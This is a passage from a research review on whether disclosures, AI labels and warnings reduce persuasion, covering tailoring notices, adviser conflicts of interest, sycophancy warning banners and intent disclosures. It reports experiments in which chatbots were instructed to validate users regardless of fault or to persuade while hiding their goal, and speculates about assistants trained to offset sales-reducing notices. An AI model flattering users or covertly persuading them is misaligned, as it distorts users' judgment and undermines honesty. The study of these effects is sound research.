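To see when openness makes ads more effective, Kim and colleagues asked Facebook users to open the "Why am I seeing this ad?" message on the first ad in their feed. The 414 people who managed to open it reported which of the four practices the message revealed. People were more interested in the ad when the practices were more acceptable, but only if their trust in Facebook was above about 3.6 out of 7. The ads were real and differed in many other ways, and everyone read an explanation, so we can't tell from the study whether an explanation made any ad more effective than no explanation would have.

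Two field experiments could show that a disclosure can make tailored content more persuasive. They ran for two weeks in 2017 on websites where loyalty program members spend their points. Each site already showed a sidebar of products chosen to suit the user, and the researchers changed only the sidebar's title.

| | Title "Recommended" | Title with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| **9,079 users, "based on your clicks on our site"** | | |
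| Rate of clicking on recommended items | 9% | 10% |
| Seconds on their pages | 6.35 | 8.52 |
| Average spending on them | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| **1,862 users, "based on what you've shared with us"** | | |
| Rate of clicking on recommended items | 8% | 12% |
| Seconds on their pages | 5.98 | 8.31 |
| Average spending on them | 0.17 | 0.11 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the fall in spending in the second experiment. These experiments are the best evidence that a truthful tailoring notice can make tailored content more effective, because the products really were tailored and the customers were really shopping. The evidence is much stronger for clicks than for purchases, which rose in only one of the two experiments.

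It is less clear that trust was responsible. Kim and colleagues did not vary trust. They assumed people trusted these sites because, in a separate survey, people reported more trust in companies whose loyalty programs they had joined (5.99 compared with 5.34 out of 7). Perhaps a title that gives a reason is more interesting than the single word "Recommended".

Other studies show that openness about targeting can put people off. In another field experiment, consumers responded badly to ads whose text revealed the information used to target them, though less so when the ad stressed enjoyment over usefulness. In research on fairness, people were less willing to buy from a company after learning that it had targeted them by demographic group. The students in the restaurant experiment showed no clear reaction of that kind, perhaps because targeting a dinner coupon by age and gender did not seem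 unfair to them.

These reactions protect people only by accident, because readers in the laboratory experiments responded to where the data came from, which has little to do with whether the message is misleading. Notices like these would put people off a fair recommendation based on facts the company inferred, and might attract them to a manipulative one based on facts they volunteered.

### When an adviser admits a conflict of interest

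The notices discussed so far affected only the reader, but an adviser who knows about a disclosure can respond to it too. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

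When the estimators learned that their adviser gained from high estimates, they discounted the advice, but by less than disclosure had led the advisers to raise it. They therefore did worse with disclosure than without it. For example, if an adviser suggests $24 instead of $20 because the conflict is disclosed, a listener who subtracts $2 for bias still ends up $2 higher than without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, and that they may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

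Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers recommend the worse of two gambles. When advisers disclosed that they would gain if listeners took it, listeners trusted the recommendation less but followed it more often. Refusing meant denying the adviser a benefit or implying that he was dishonest. This pressure fell when someone else made the disclosure, when listeners could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

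Later experiments did not always find harm. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and many declined when they would have had to disclose it. Advisers in the jar experiment did not have this choice because the researchers had assigned the conflicts. A disclosure rule may do more good by leading companies to drop practices they would have to disclose than by warning customers.

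### How much of this applies to an AI assistant

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so the rest is inference.

The appeal of fit probably carries over to assistants in a weaker form, because someone who asks an assistant about credit cards already expects an answer to her own question. A student looking at a restaurant ad has no reason to think it was meant for her until she sees a notice. The label effect could still be strong, because an assistant can state outright what an ad only implies. For example, "I chose this card because you're careful with money" discloses the tailoring and also gives the user a flattering reason to accept the card.

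Two results suggest that such a notice does not always help the persuader. In the flood-barrier experiment, an assistant with a neutral tone became less persuasive when it announced that it was explaining things through the user's field or hobby. Carrella and colleagues suggested that some readers took their popup as confirmation that the ad suited them, but the popup lowered ratings slightly on average. It was worded as a warning, whereas the restaurant notice was neutral and the sidebar titles made personalization sound like a service.

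The source of the data is harder to classify in an assistant than on a website. A goal the user typed into the chat is information she stated herself, used in the same place she stated it, which is the most acceptable combination. A memory the system created unasked, like most ChatGPT memories, is closer to an inference. Bank records come from another company, but the user connected the account herself. Kim and colleagues did not test data that came from elsewhere with the user's permission, so we can't predict from their results how she would react to a notice about her restaurant spending.

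A company that writes its own notices can take advantage of these differences. A notice that says "Based on what you've told me" may be true of an answer that also draws on inferred traits, but it mentions only the source most likely to please users. John, one of the researchers, agreed in The Intercept that firms have "a disincentive" to reveal practices that customers would find unsavory. If a rule requires a notice but lets the company choose which data to mention, the notice could work as advertising.

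The social pressure that Sah and colleagues found should be weaker with an assistant, because the user usually decides alone, can come back later, and does no obvious harm to a chatbot by ignoring it. Exaggeration is a more serious concern. Although a chatbot cannot feel licensed to mislead, it can adjust its arguments to a disclosure, as the bookselling chatbot did when it sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality. If a developer trained an assistant to maximize sales while showing a notice that reduced them, the training would favor arguments that made up for the loss.

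## Do warnings protect people from an assistant that agrees with them?

An assistant can also tailor its answers to the opinions a user states in the chat. Suppose a woman says she was right to leave her sister out of a family dinner. A sycophantic assistant tells her the decision was reasonable. It would have supported her sister if her sister had asked instead.

Sycophancy differs from advertising because nobody has to benefit from the particular conclusion a user reaches. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that picks whatever reply best supports the user's latest statement. The reply makes her more confident, so she is more likely to say the same thing again, and the chatbot supports it again. She can end up certain of something false without anyone having planned it. The developer may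 still profit if agreeable answers bring her back, whatever she ends up believing.

Researchers can measure an advertisement's effect by counting how many people move toward the advertiser's position. Sycophancy makes people hold the opinion they started with more firmly, so researchers have to measure how confident people are, how extreme their views become, or whether they fail to do things they would otherwise have done, such as apologizing.

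### What agreement does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read one AI reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The AI either endorsed the participant's actions or disapproved of them.

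Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, improving the situation or changing their behavior. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
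| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

These are large effects for such short exchanges, but they probably overstate the harm of agreement. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The comparison AI also criticized people, so the gap includes the effects of both criticism and approval. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. As with the mismatched political ads, the experiments did not measure U,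 the effect of an untailored message.

Participants preferred the AI that endorsed them. After the live chat, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the stated source, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. A warning that made the AI seem less objective might therefore weaken the effect, although the researchers did not randomize perceived objectivity.

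Sycophancy affects political opinions too. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four AI models. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts caused this change, while validation made the chat more enjoyable. The researchers warn of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI", according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

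Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They detected no difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a sizable one. People were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion after talking to a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement than after talking to the ordinary model. Participants also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying.

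### A warning above the chat

Lawmakers have begun to consider warning labels for chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels work against sycophancy. The experiment closely followed the design of Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study. Each of the 2,610 participants recalled a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

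Everyone talked to the same chatbot, a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the page:

- The control group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read, "This chatbot is AI, not human."
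- The sycophancy banner identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact banner repeated the sycophancy warning and added that this had "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being".

The banner stayed above the chat throughout, so participants could see it for much longer than readers usually see a sponsorship label. The table shows the difference between each banner and no banner, in standard deviations. A protective warning would lower participants' sense of being in the right and raise their willingness to repair.

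| Outcome | Basic banner | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
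| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit warnings somewhat lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not significantly change how they judged themselves or what they intended to do about the dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see sycophantic AI without reliably reducing its influence, and may give "a false sense of protection".

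Ibrahim and colleagues also cite *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, in which Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes in political discussions. This result suggests that the problem extends beyond personal disputes, but Ibrahim and colleagues give no figures for it, so readers cannot tell how large a benefit the warnings could still have had.

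### How much could the warnings have helped?

It is fair to say that warnings do not *reliably* reduce sycophancy's influence. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, which the data support less well.

Before the experiment, the researchers decided to treat a warning as having no meaningful benefit if its whole 95% interval fell short of a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For feeling in the right, the intervals for the explicit warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so neither meets this criterion. For willingness to repair, the impact banner meets it, with an upper limit of 0.09, but the sycophancy banner does not, with an upper limit of 0.17. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a small but meaningful benefit in three of the four comparisons. If a warning really lowered feeling in the right by 0.08, an experiment of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant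 effect.

The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it looks. The impact banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and participants' sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only one of these effects is statistically significant, but they are almost the same size. The evidence for a gap is better for willingness to repair, where the estimates are 0.06 and −0.01.

Averaging the effects of the two explicit warnings gives more precise estimates. If the four groups were about equal in size, the warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by about 0.085 (interval −0.18 to 0.01) and raised their willingness to repair by about 0.025 (interval −0.07 to 0.12). The best guess is that warnings made people slightly less sure they were in the right and hardly more willing to apologize.

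Even so, we cannot tell from the experiment what share of the harm the warnings removed. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so U is missing from the formula (T − D) / (T − U). The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues can stand in for the missing group, because it used a similar chatbot and measured the same outcomes. Its published intervals imply that endorsement raised participants' sense of being in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to repair by about 0.26.

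By that measure, the warnings removed about 13% of the effect on feeling in the right, and at most about 28%. They removed about 10% of the effect on willingness to repair, but the interval extends to almost half. The margin of 0.15 would be about 58% of the effect on willingness to repair, which is far too much to call negligible. These shares are rough because they combine two experiments with different participants and use the gap between endorsement and criticism in place of the gap between endorsement and a neutral reply. If the true harm is smaller than the gap between endorsement and criticism, the warnings removed a larger share of it.

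The experiment also did not measure V, the effect of the same warning when the chatbot is not sycophantic. Reading that a chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong" could lead people to dismiss an honest assistant that had good reason to take their side. Nobody in the experiment talked to such an assistant, so it can't show whether people lost trust only in flattery.

### Why knowing about the bias may not be enough

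Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think about the chatbot but not how the conversation feels. Neither explicit warning detectably lowered participants' ratings of how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for the chatbot made them feel. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood. This explanation fits the results, but the warning experiment did not vary how understood people felt, so it can't show that this feeling caused the chatbot's influence.

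Another possibility is the third-person effect, people's tendency to believe that a bias affects others but not themselves. The banner says that the chatbot agrees with people "even when you are wrong," so a user who thinks she was right about the dinner can accept the warning and still decide that it doesn't concern her. The chatbot has also been giving her reasons to think she was right. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought the warning applied to them.

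A user also has little motive to look for flaws in an argument she likes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a short warning cut persuasion by about 48%, but the AI argued mostly against what participants believed. Some people who notice sycophancy are happy with it. Chandra and colleagues cite interviews in which one person said people don't take a "yes man" seriously, but another described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

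Flattery may also work on people who recognize it as insincere. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store, according to HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research. They measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions of it, then asked again three days later. Students discounted the flattery when they thought about it, but a favorable instant reaction remained. The American Marketing Association's *Even phony flattery helps close deals* reports that this reaction had more influence than the considered opinion.

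The parallel with AI is imperfect because Chan and Sengupta studied how people felt about the flatterer, whereas a sycophantic assistant does harm by affecting how people judge themselves. Unlike a leaflet praising a shopper's taste, an assistant can also give arguments. It can explain at length to a user why leaving out her sister was reasonable, and she may remember the explanation after she has stopped trusting the assistant.

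The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show why discounting such explanations is hard even for someone who reasons perfectly. In their model, the chatbot has two facts to choose from in each round, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, so the user gets a misleading fact 40% of the time. Suppose instead that the user states a false belief, and the chatbot reports only true facts but picks one that agrees with her whenever it can. She then gets a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two is misleading, which happens 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

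A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial will multiply the odds of her false belief by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 each time she gets a misleading fact. If she knew that it always chose agreeable facts, she would multiply them by only 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3. Here 0.84 is the chance that at least one fact would support her belief if it were true, and 0.64 is the chance if it were false. She should therefore give less weight to evidence from a chatbot that she knows favors agreeable facts, but how much less depends on how often it does so, and a banner that says the chatbot "may agree" doesn't include that figure.

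Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Some simulated users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out how often the chatbot was sycophantic. They became 99% sure of a falsehood much less often than users who assumed the chatbot was impartial. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still did so more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, they could spot a chatbot that made up evidence. A chatbot that presented only true facts was harder to spot and misled informed users more.

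These results are more encouraging about warnings than the experiment is, probably because the simulated users knew far more than a banner could teach and applied it without error. The results also suggest that stopping an assistant from making things up would not solve the problem. Batista and Griffiths (2026) make a similar argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it by asking people to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. People who got examples from an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds. They would have learned more from examples drawn at random from the true rule, some of which would have contradicted their guesses.

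If selective evidence is the main cause, a user who sees a warning learns that something may be missing, but not what it is. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view. A user who reads the banner and becomes suspicious still hasn't heard her sister's side. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having the assistant present several perspectives or ask questions before it takes a position. Users may not like this, given how they rated the more accurate assistant in Naveed and Fain's study.

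## Does disclosing persuasive intent work better than an AI label?

In the sycophancy experiment, telling people that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference. Lawmakers still increasingly require AI labels, partly in the hope that people will think more critically about machine-written text. Researchers have tested both AI labels and disclosures of persuasive intent with AI systems instructed to change people's minds.

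### Labels that people believed

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message written by the AI model GPT-4o. The message supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

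The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who got the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support in this group rose 0.11 points more than in the group with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed only about 18% of the messages' effect.

Readers may slightly prefer human experts. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label, with an interval for the difference from −2.89 to 0.80. But a law requiring AI labels would leave human writing unlabeled, so the comparison with no label matters more. The AI label also called the AI an "expert", which recommends the message as well as disclosing its source. A label without that word might have weakened the messages more.

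In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's label changes how much it persuades people. Each of 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief, and GPT-4o argued against it. Participants' confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between participants for whom the chatbot was introduced as an AI and those for whom it was introduced as an "expert".

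That contrast was weaker than it sounds, because only 45% of the people who wrote about the "expert" after talking to it clearly took it for a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The study also had no group that talked to a chatbot without a description. Boissin and colleagues think the chatbot persuaded people through the facts it gave, which would explain why its identity mattered so little. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) partly disagree, concluding in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots reduce these beliefs "despite being perceived as AI".

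### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) directly compared disclosing persuasive intent with an AI label. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults had a conversation of two to six turns with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Its instructions, taken from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

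One group saw an ordinary chat window. Before chatting, a second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the chat. The third group's card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and its actual instructions, including an instruction to hide its goal. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". Both cards stayed on screen for at least 10 seconds.

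| Notice | Participants | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting views, the researchers estimated the AI label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The effect passed an equivalence test with a margin of 3.7 points. That margin is generous, at 29% of the chatbot's effect, but the interval is much narrower. Even at the end of the interval most favorable to the label, it would have removed only about 16% of the chatbot's effect.

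The intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), and by 6.77 points compared with no notice (4.36 to 9.19). If we treat the original 12.6 points as exact, the disclosure removed about 54% of the chatbot's effect (35% to 73%). This result is much clearer than those for any of the tailoring notices.

People learned almost nothing new from the AI label. About 98% of the participants without a label already knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. Of those shown the label, 97.8% recalled it, so few people overlooked it. But the label's lack of novelty can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people without a label thought an AI had written the message, so the label was news to many readers, yet it did not weaken the message.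 Knowing that an AI wrote an argument may give people little reason to reject it.

Compared with the AI label, the intent disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89) and counterarguing, which means looking for flaws and objecting silently, by 0.49 (0.31 to 0.67). Participants rated the conversation as more manipulative but did not become significantly angrier. During the chat, 15.5% of those who saw the intent disclosure openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5% of those who saw only the AI label. Persuasion knowledge theory predicts this pattern. However, participants reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, so the experiment doesn't establish that counterarguing caused the smaller shift in opinion.

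People who saw no notice also had some idea of what the chatbot was doing, with persuasion knowledge averaging about 4.6 out of 7. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, people rated the openly persuasive chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed the autumn, but it still changed their attitudes. Perhaps the disclosure helped because it came first, so people could weigh each claim with the chatbot's goal in mind. Without it, they may have recognized the goal only when answering the survey, after they had absorbed the arguments.

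After such a warning, some people may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had persuaded them. The open disagreement in the chats suggests that at least some of the resistance was real, but a choice with real consequences for them would be better evidence.

### How far the result extends

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the goal, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so they cannot tell which part worked. The instruction to hide the goal may have mattered a great deal, because it shows bad faith. A company that openly disclosed its assistant's intent would have no such instruction to reveal, so its notice might have less effect.

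Only 79.1% of people shown the intent disclosure later recalled it correctly. If it worked only on those who remembered it, its effect on them was about 8.6 points. Recall would probably be lower outside an experiment, where nobody has to look at the disclosure for 10 seconds. The effect may also fade as people get used to the disclosure, which this experiment couldn't test because it measured a single exposure.

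The experiment may have missed part of the disclosure's protection because participants had to complete at least two rounds of conversation. In ordinary use, some people would close the window after reading that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion. The researchers also chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. This probably matters less, because the disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.16 points on the half of the policies where people were less persuadable and by 7.62 points on the other half.

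The chatbot had no information about which notice a person had seen. An assistant that could see the notice might acknowledge that it has a goal and then explain why the user should share that goal.

The experiment also did not vary tailoring. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.77 points, about 16 times the 0.43 points that personal data added in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. A notice with an effect this large could make a tailored message less persuasive than an untailored one without a notice, even if readers learned nothing about how tailoring works.

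### Which warnings lower persuasion?

Psychologists studied such warnings, which they call forewarnings, long before chatbots. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the older experiments in two meta-analyses. People tended to defend their views and resist when the persuasive message actually followed the warning, or when the topic was involving and concerned immediate outcomes. But when the topic was less involving, people who were still waiting for the message moved toward agreeing with it, perhaps to avoid looking gullible later.

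The intent disclosure fits the first pattern because the chatbot started arguing right after people read the card. The second pattern is a reason not to put a warning in a settings menu, far from any message it could help people resist.

Orchinik and Rand found that a much less specific warning also worked. Their AI literacy lesson, a short text shown before the chat, explained that AI models can make honest mistakes, but that someone can also prompt them "to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points (interval 0.74 to 2.89) on a 100-point scale that combined four attitude questions with a choice of which charity should receive $100.

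In the second experiment, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.23 points (interval −0.04 to 6.51). A warning that also named the side the AI had instructions to argue for reduced it by 3.50 points. Naming the side had no detectable added benefit, but the experiment could have missed a benefit of about 3 points, which is nearly as large as the effect of the general warning.

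The reported 48% reduction is an average of percentages that the researchers calculated separately for each topic and style of argument. In the same experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by an average of 2.06 points, and the average change without a warning was 8.42 points, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. Both figures are valid, and they differ because the averages weight the two experiments differently. But the 48% figure is less certain than its interval of 37% to 60% suggests.

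A warning about bias that doesn't mention persuasion can have very little effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. One group first read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. One of these two also received facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party.

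The table shows the share of the AI's total effect that each of these notices removed. In the first three rows and the last, the shares are the published estimates divided by the change without a notice (or, for Gallegos and colleagues, by the average change). A negative share means the AI was more persuasive with the notice.

| Experiment | What the notice told people | Share of the AI's effect removed |
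|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI model wrote the message | −1% (−20% to 18%) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were chatting with an AI | 0% (−20% to 19%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased in some way | 2% (−12% to 17%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with Altman's political links | 28% (16% to 40%) |
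| Orchinik and Rand | Someone can prompt AI to persuade or manipulate | 46% (33% to 58%) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot's goal, method and instructions | 54% (35% to 73%) |

The experiments used different models, topics and scales, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. However, a single experiment randomly assigned people to vague or partisan warnings and found a statistically significant difference between them. A warning may not need to reveal a motive, since the weaker partisan warning described the bias as inadvertent. The successful warnings may all have given people a reason to expect the AI to argue against their views. That would also fit the weak effect of sycophancy warnings, where the AI took the user's side. No experiment has varied this feature alone.

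### When people write the argument themselves

Warnings failed in a study of writing assistants by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Participants wrote short essays while an AI tool suggested phrases that favored one side. In the first experiment, with 1,485 people, their opinions moved toward the tool's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with people who wrote alone. The tool changed opinions more than a list of the same arguments did. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of its suggestions.

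The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, and "nothing helped". Without a confidence interval for the warnings' effect, it's hard to say how large a benefit the experiment could have missed.

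Timing doesn't easily explain why these warnings failed when others worked. Orchinik and Rand also gave their warning before the task, and it did not stay on screen. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning beside each biased suggestion. That might help, but in the sycophancy experiment, a banner that stayed above the chat throughout made little difference.

Wording may explain part of the difference, since a warning that a tool is biased tells people less about what to expect than a warning that it is trying to persuade them. But the task probably matters more. Both the intent disclosure and the stronger partisan warning led people to argue more with a chatbot, while people writing an essay have nobody to argue with. A warning about the tool also does not undo the ways that writing with it may affect opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their opinions to match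 what they wrote, infer their opinions from it, or simply have the tool's arguments fresh in mind.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds another explanation. Its participants accepted only suggestions they agreed with, so they had reason to feel in control, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they considered. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to help her write down her financial priorities may reject every sentence that seems wrong and still end up with a list that leaves out something she would have thought of herself.

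### More discerning, or only more distrustful?

A warning makes people more discerning if it reduces the influence of misleading advice more than that of sound advice. If it reduces both equally, its value depends on how often the AI misleads. Suppose an assistant moves people's beliefs by 10 points in every conversation, toward the truth in nine out of ten and away from it in the tenth. A warning that halves the assistant's influence would prevent 5 points of error in one conversation but lose 5 points of correction in each of the other nine.

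The partisan warnings tested by DiGiuseppe and Robison helped preserve misconceptions. The chatbot had instructions to stay truthful and argue for the view most economists hold, so people who were less persuaded kept more of their misconception. Among people who had strongly held one, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning. General trust in AI chatbots also fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again fell by 0.20.

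The warnings used only factual statements and authentic photographs, but Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left. The researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups responded. Someone can therefore use selected true facts to get people to ignore an accurate chatbot.

Orchinik and Rand offer more encouraging evidence. Their warning reduced trust in generative AI by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a 2.35-point fall to a 0.69-point rise. They infer that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But people can keep their general opinion of AI and still dismiss a particular answer because it came with a warning. No participant saw the warning before talking to a chatbot that gave a balanced account, so V, the effect of an untailored message with the same notice, is again missing.

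An intent disclosure has an advantage here because it would appear only on chatbots instructed to persuade, so it wouldn't affect ordinary answers if companies report their instructions honestly. But it would still weaken persuasion for good causes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might use chatbots to inform people, and the disclosure they tested made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for the campaign.

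Discernment is easier to test on tasks with a right answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) gave people AI recommendations in a medical task and told them how often the AI was wrong. Stressing the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy made people less likely to follow incorrect recommendations and to pick up the AI's bias. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time is right 80% of the time, so emphasis can change behavior even when the information is the same. But this shows better discernment only if people's use of incorrect recommendations fell more than their use of correct ones.

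One method did make people more discerning, though about targeting rather than the merits of a message. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed 284 women in the UK ten beauty ads, five written for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which were aimed at their own personality. Before seeing the ads, half the women took an eight-question extraversion test and learned how they compared with other people, while the rest took an unrelated test. Those who took the extraversion test were 90% accurate, compared with 64% for the others, a gain of 26 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 35).

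General suspicion can't explain this gain. A participant who thought every ad was aimed at them would have scored only 50%, because half of the ads were not. A second experiment found that completing the test helped even when participants didn't see their results, but reading a description of extraversion did not help. People needed to think about themselves, which may be why general explanations of personalization do so little.

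But Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether the ads became less persuasive. In the stock-ranking experiment, people recognized that the AI had tailored its arguments to them and were still more likely to change their ranking. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues had also told the women to look for targeting, which few people do when they read an ad. And they tested only one personality trait, while an assistant can draw on a user's salary, debts, values and past conversations at once.

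## What do laws and AI companies disclose about tailoring today?

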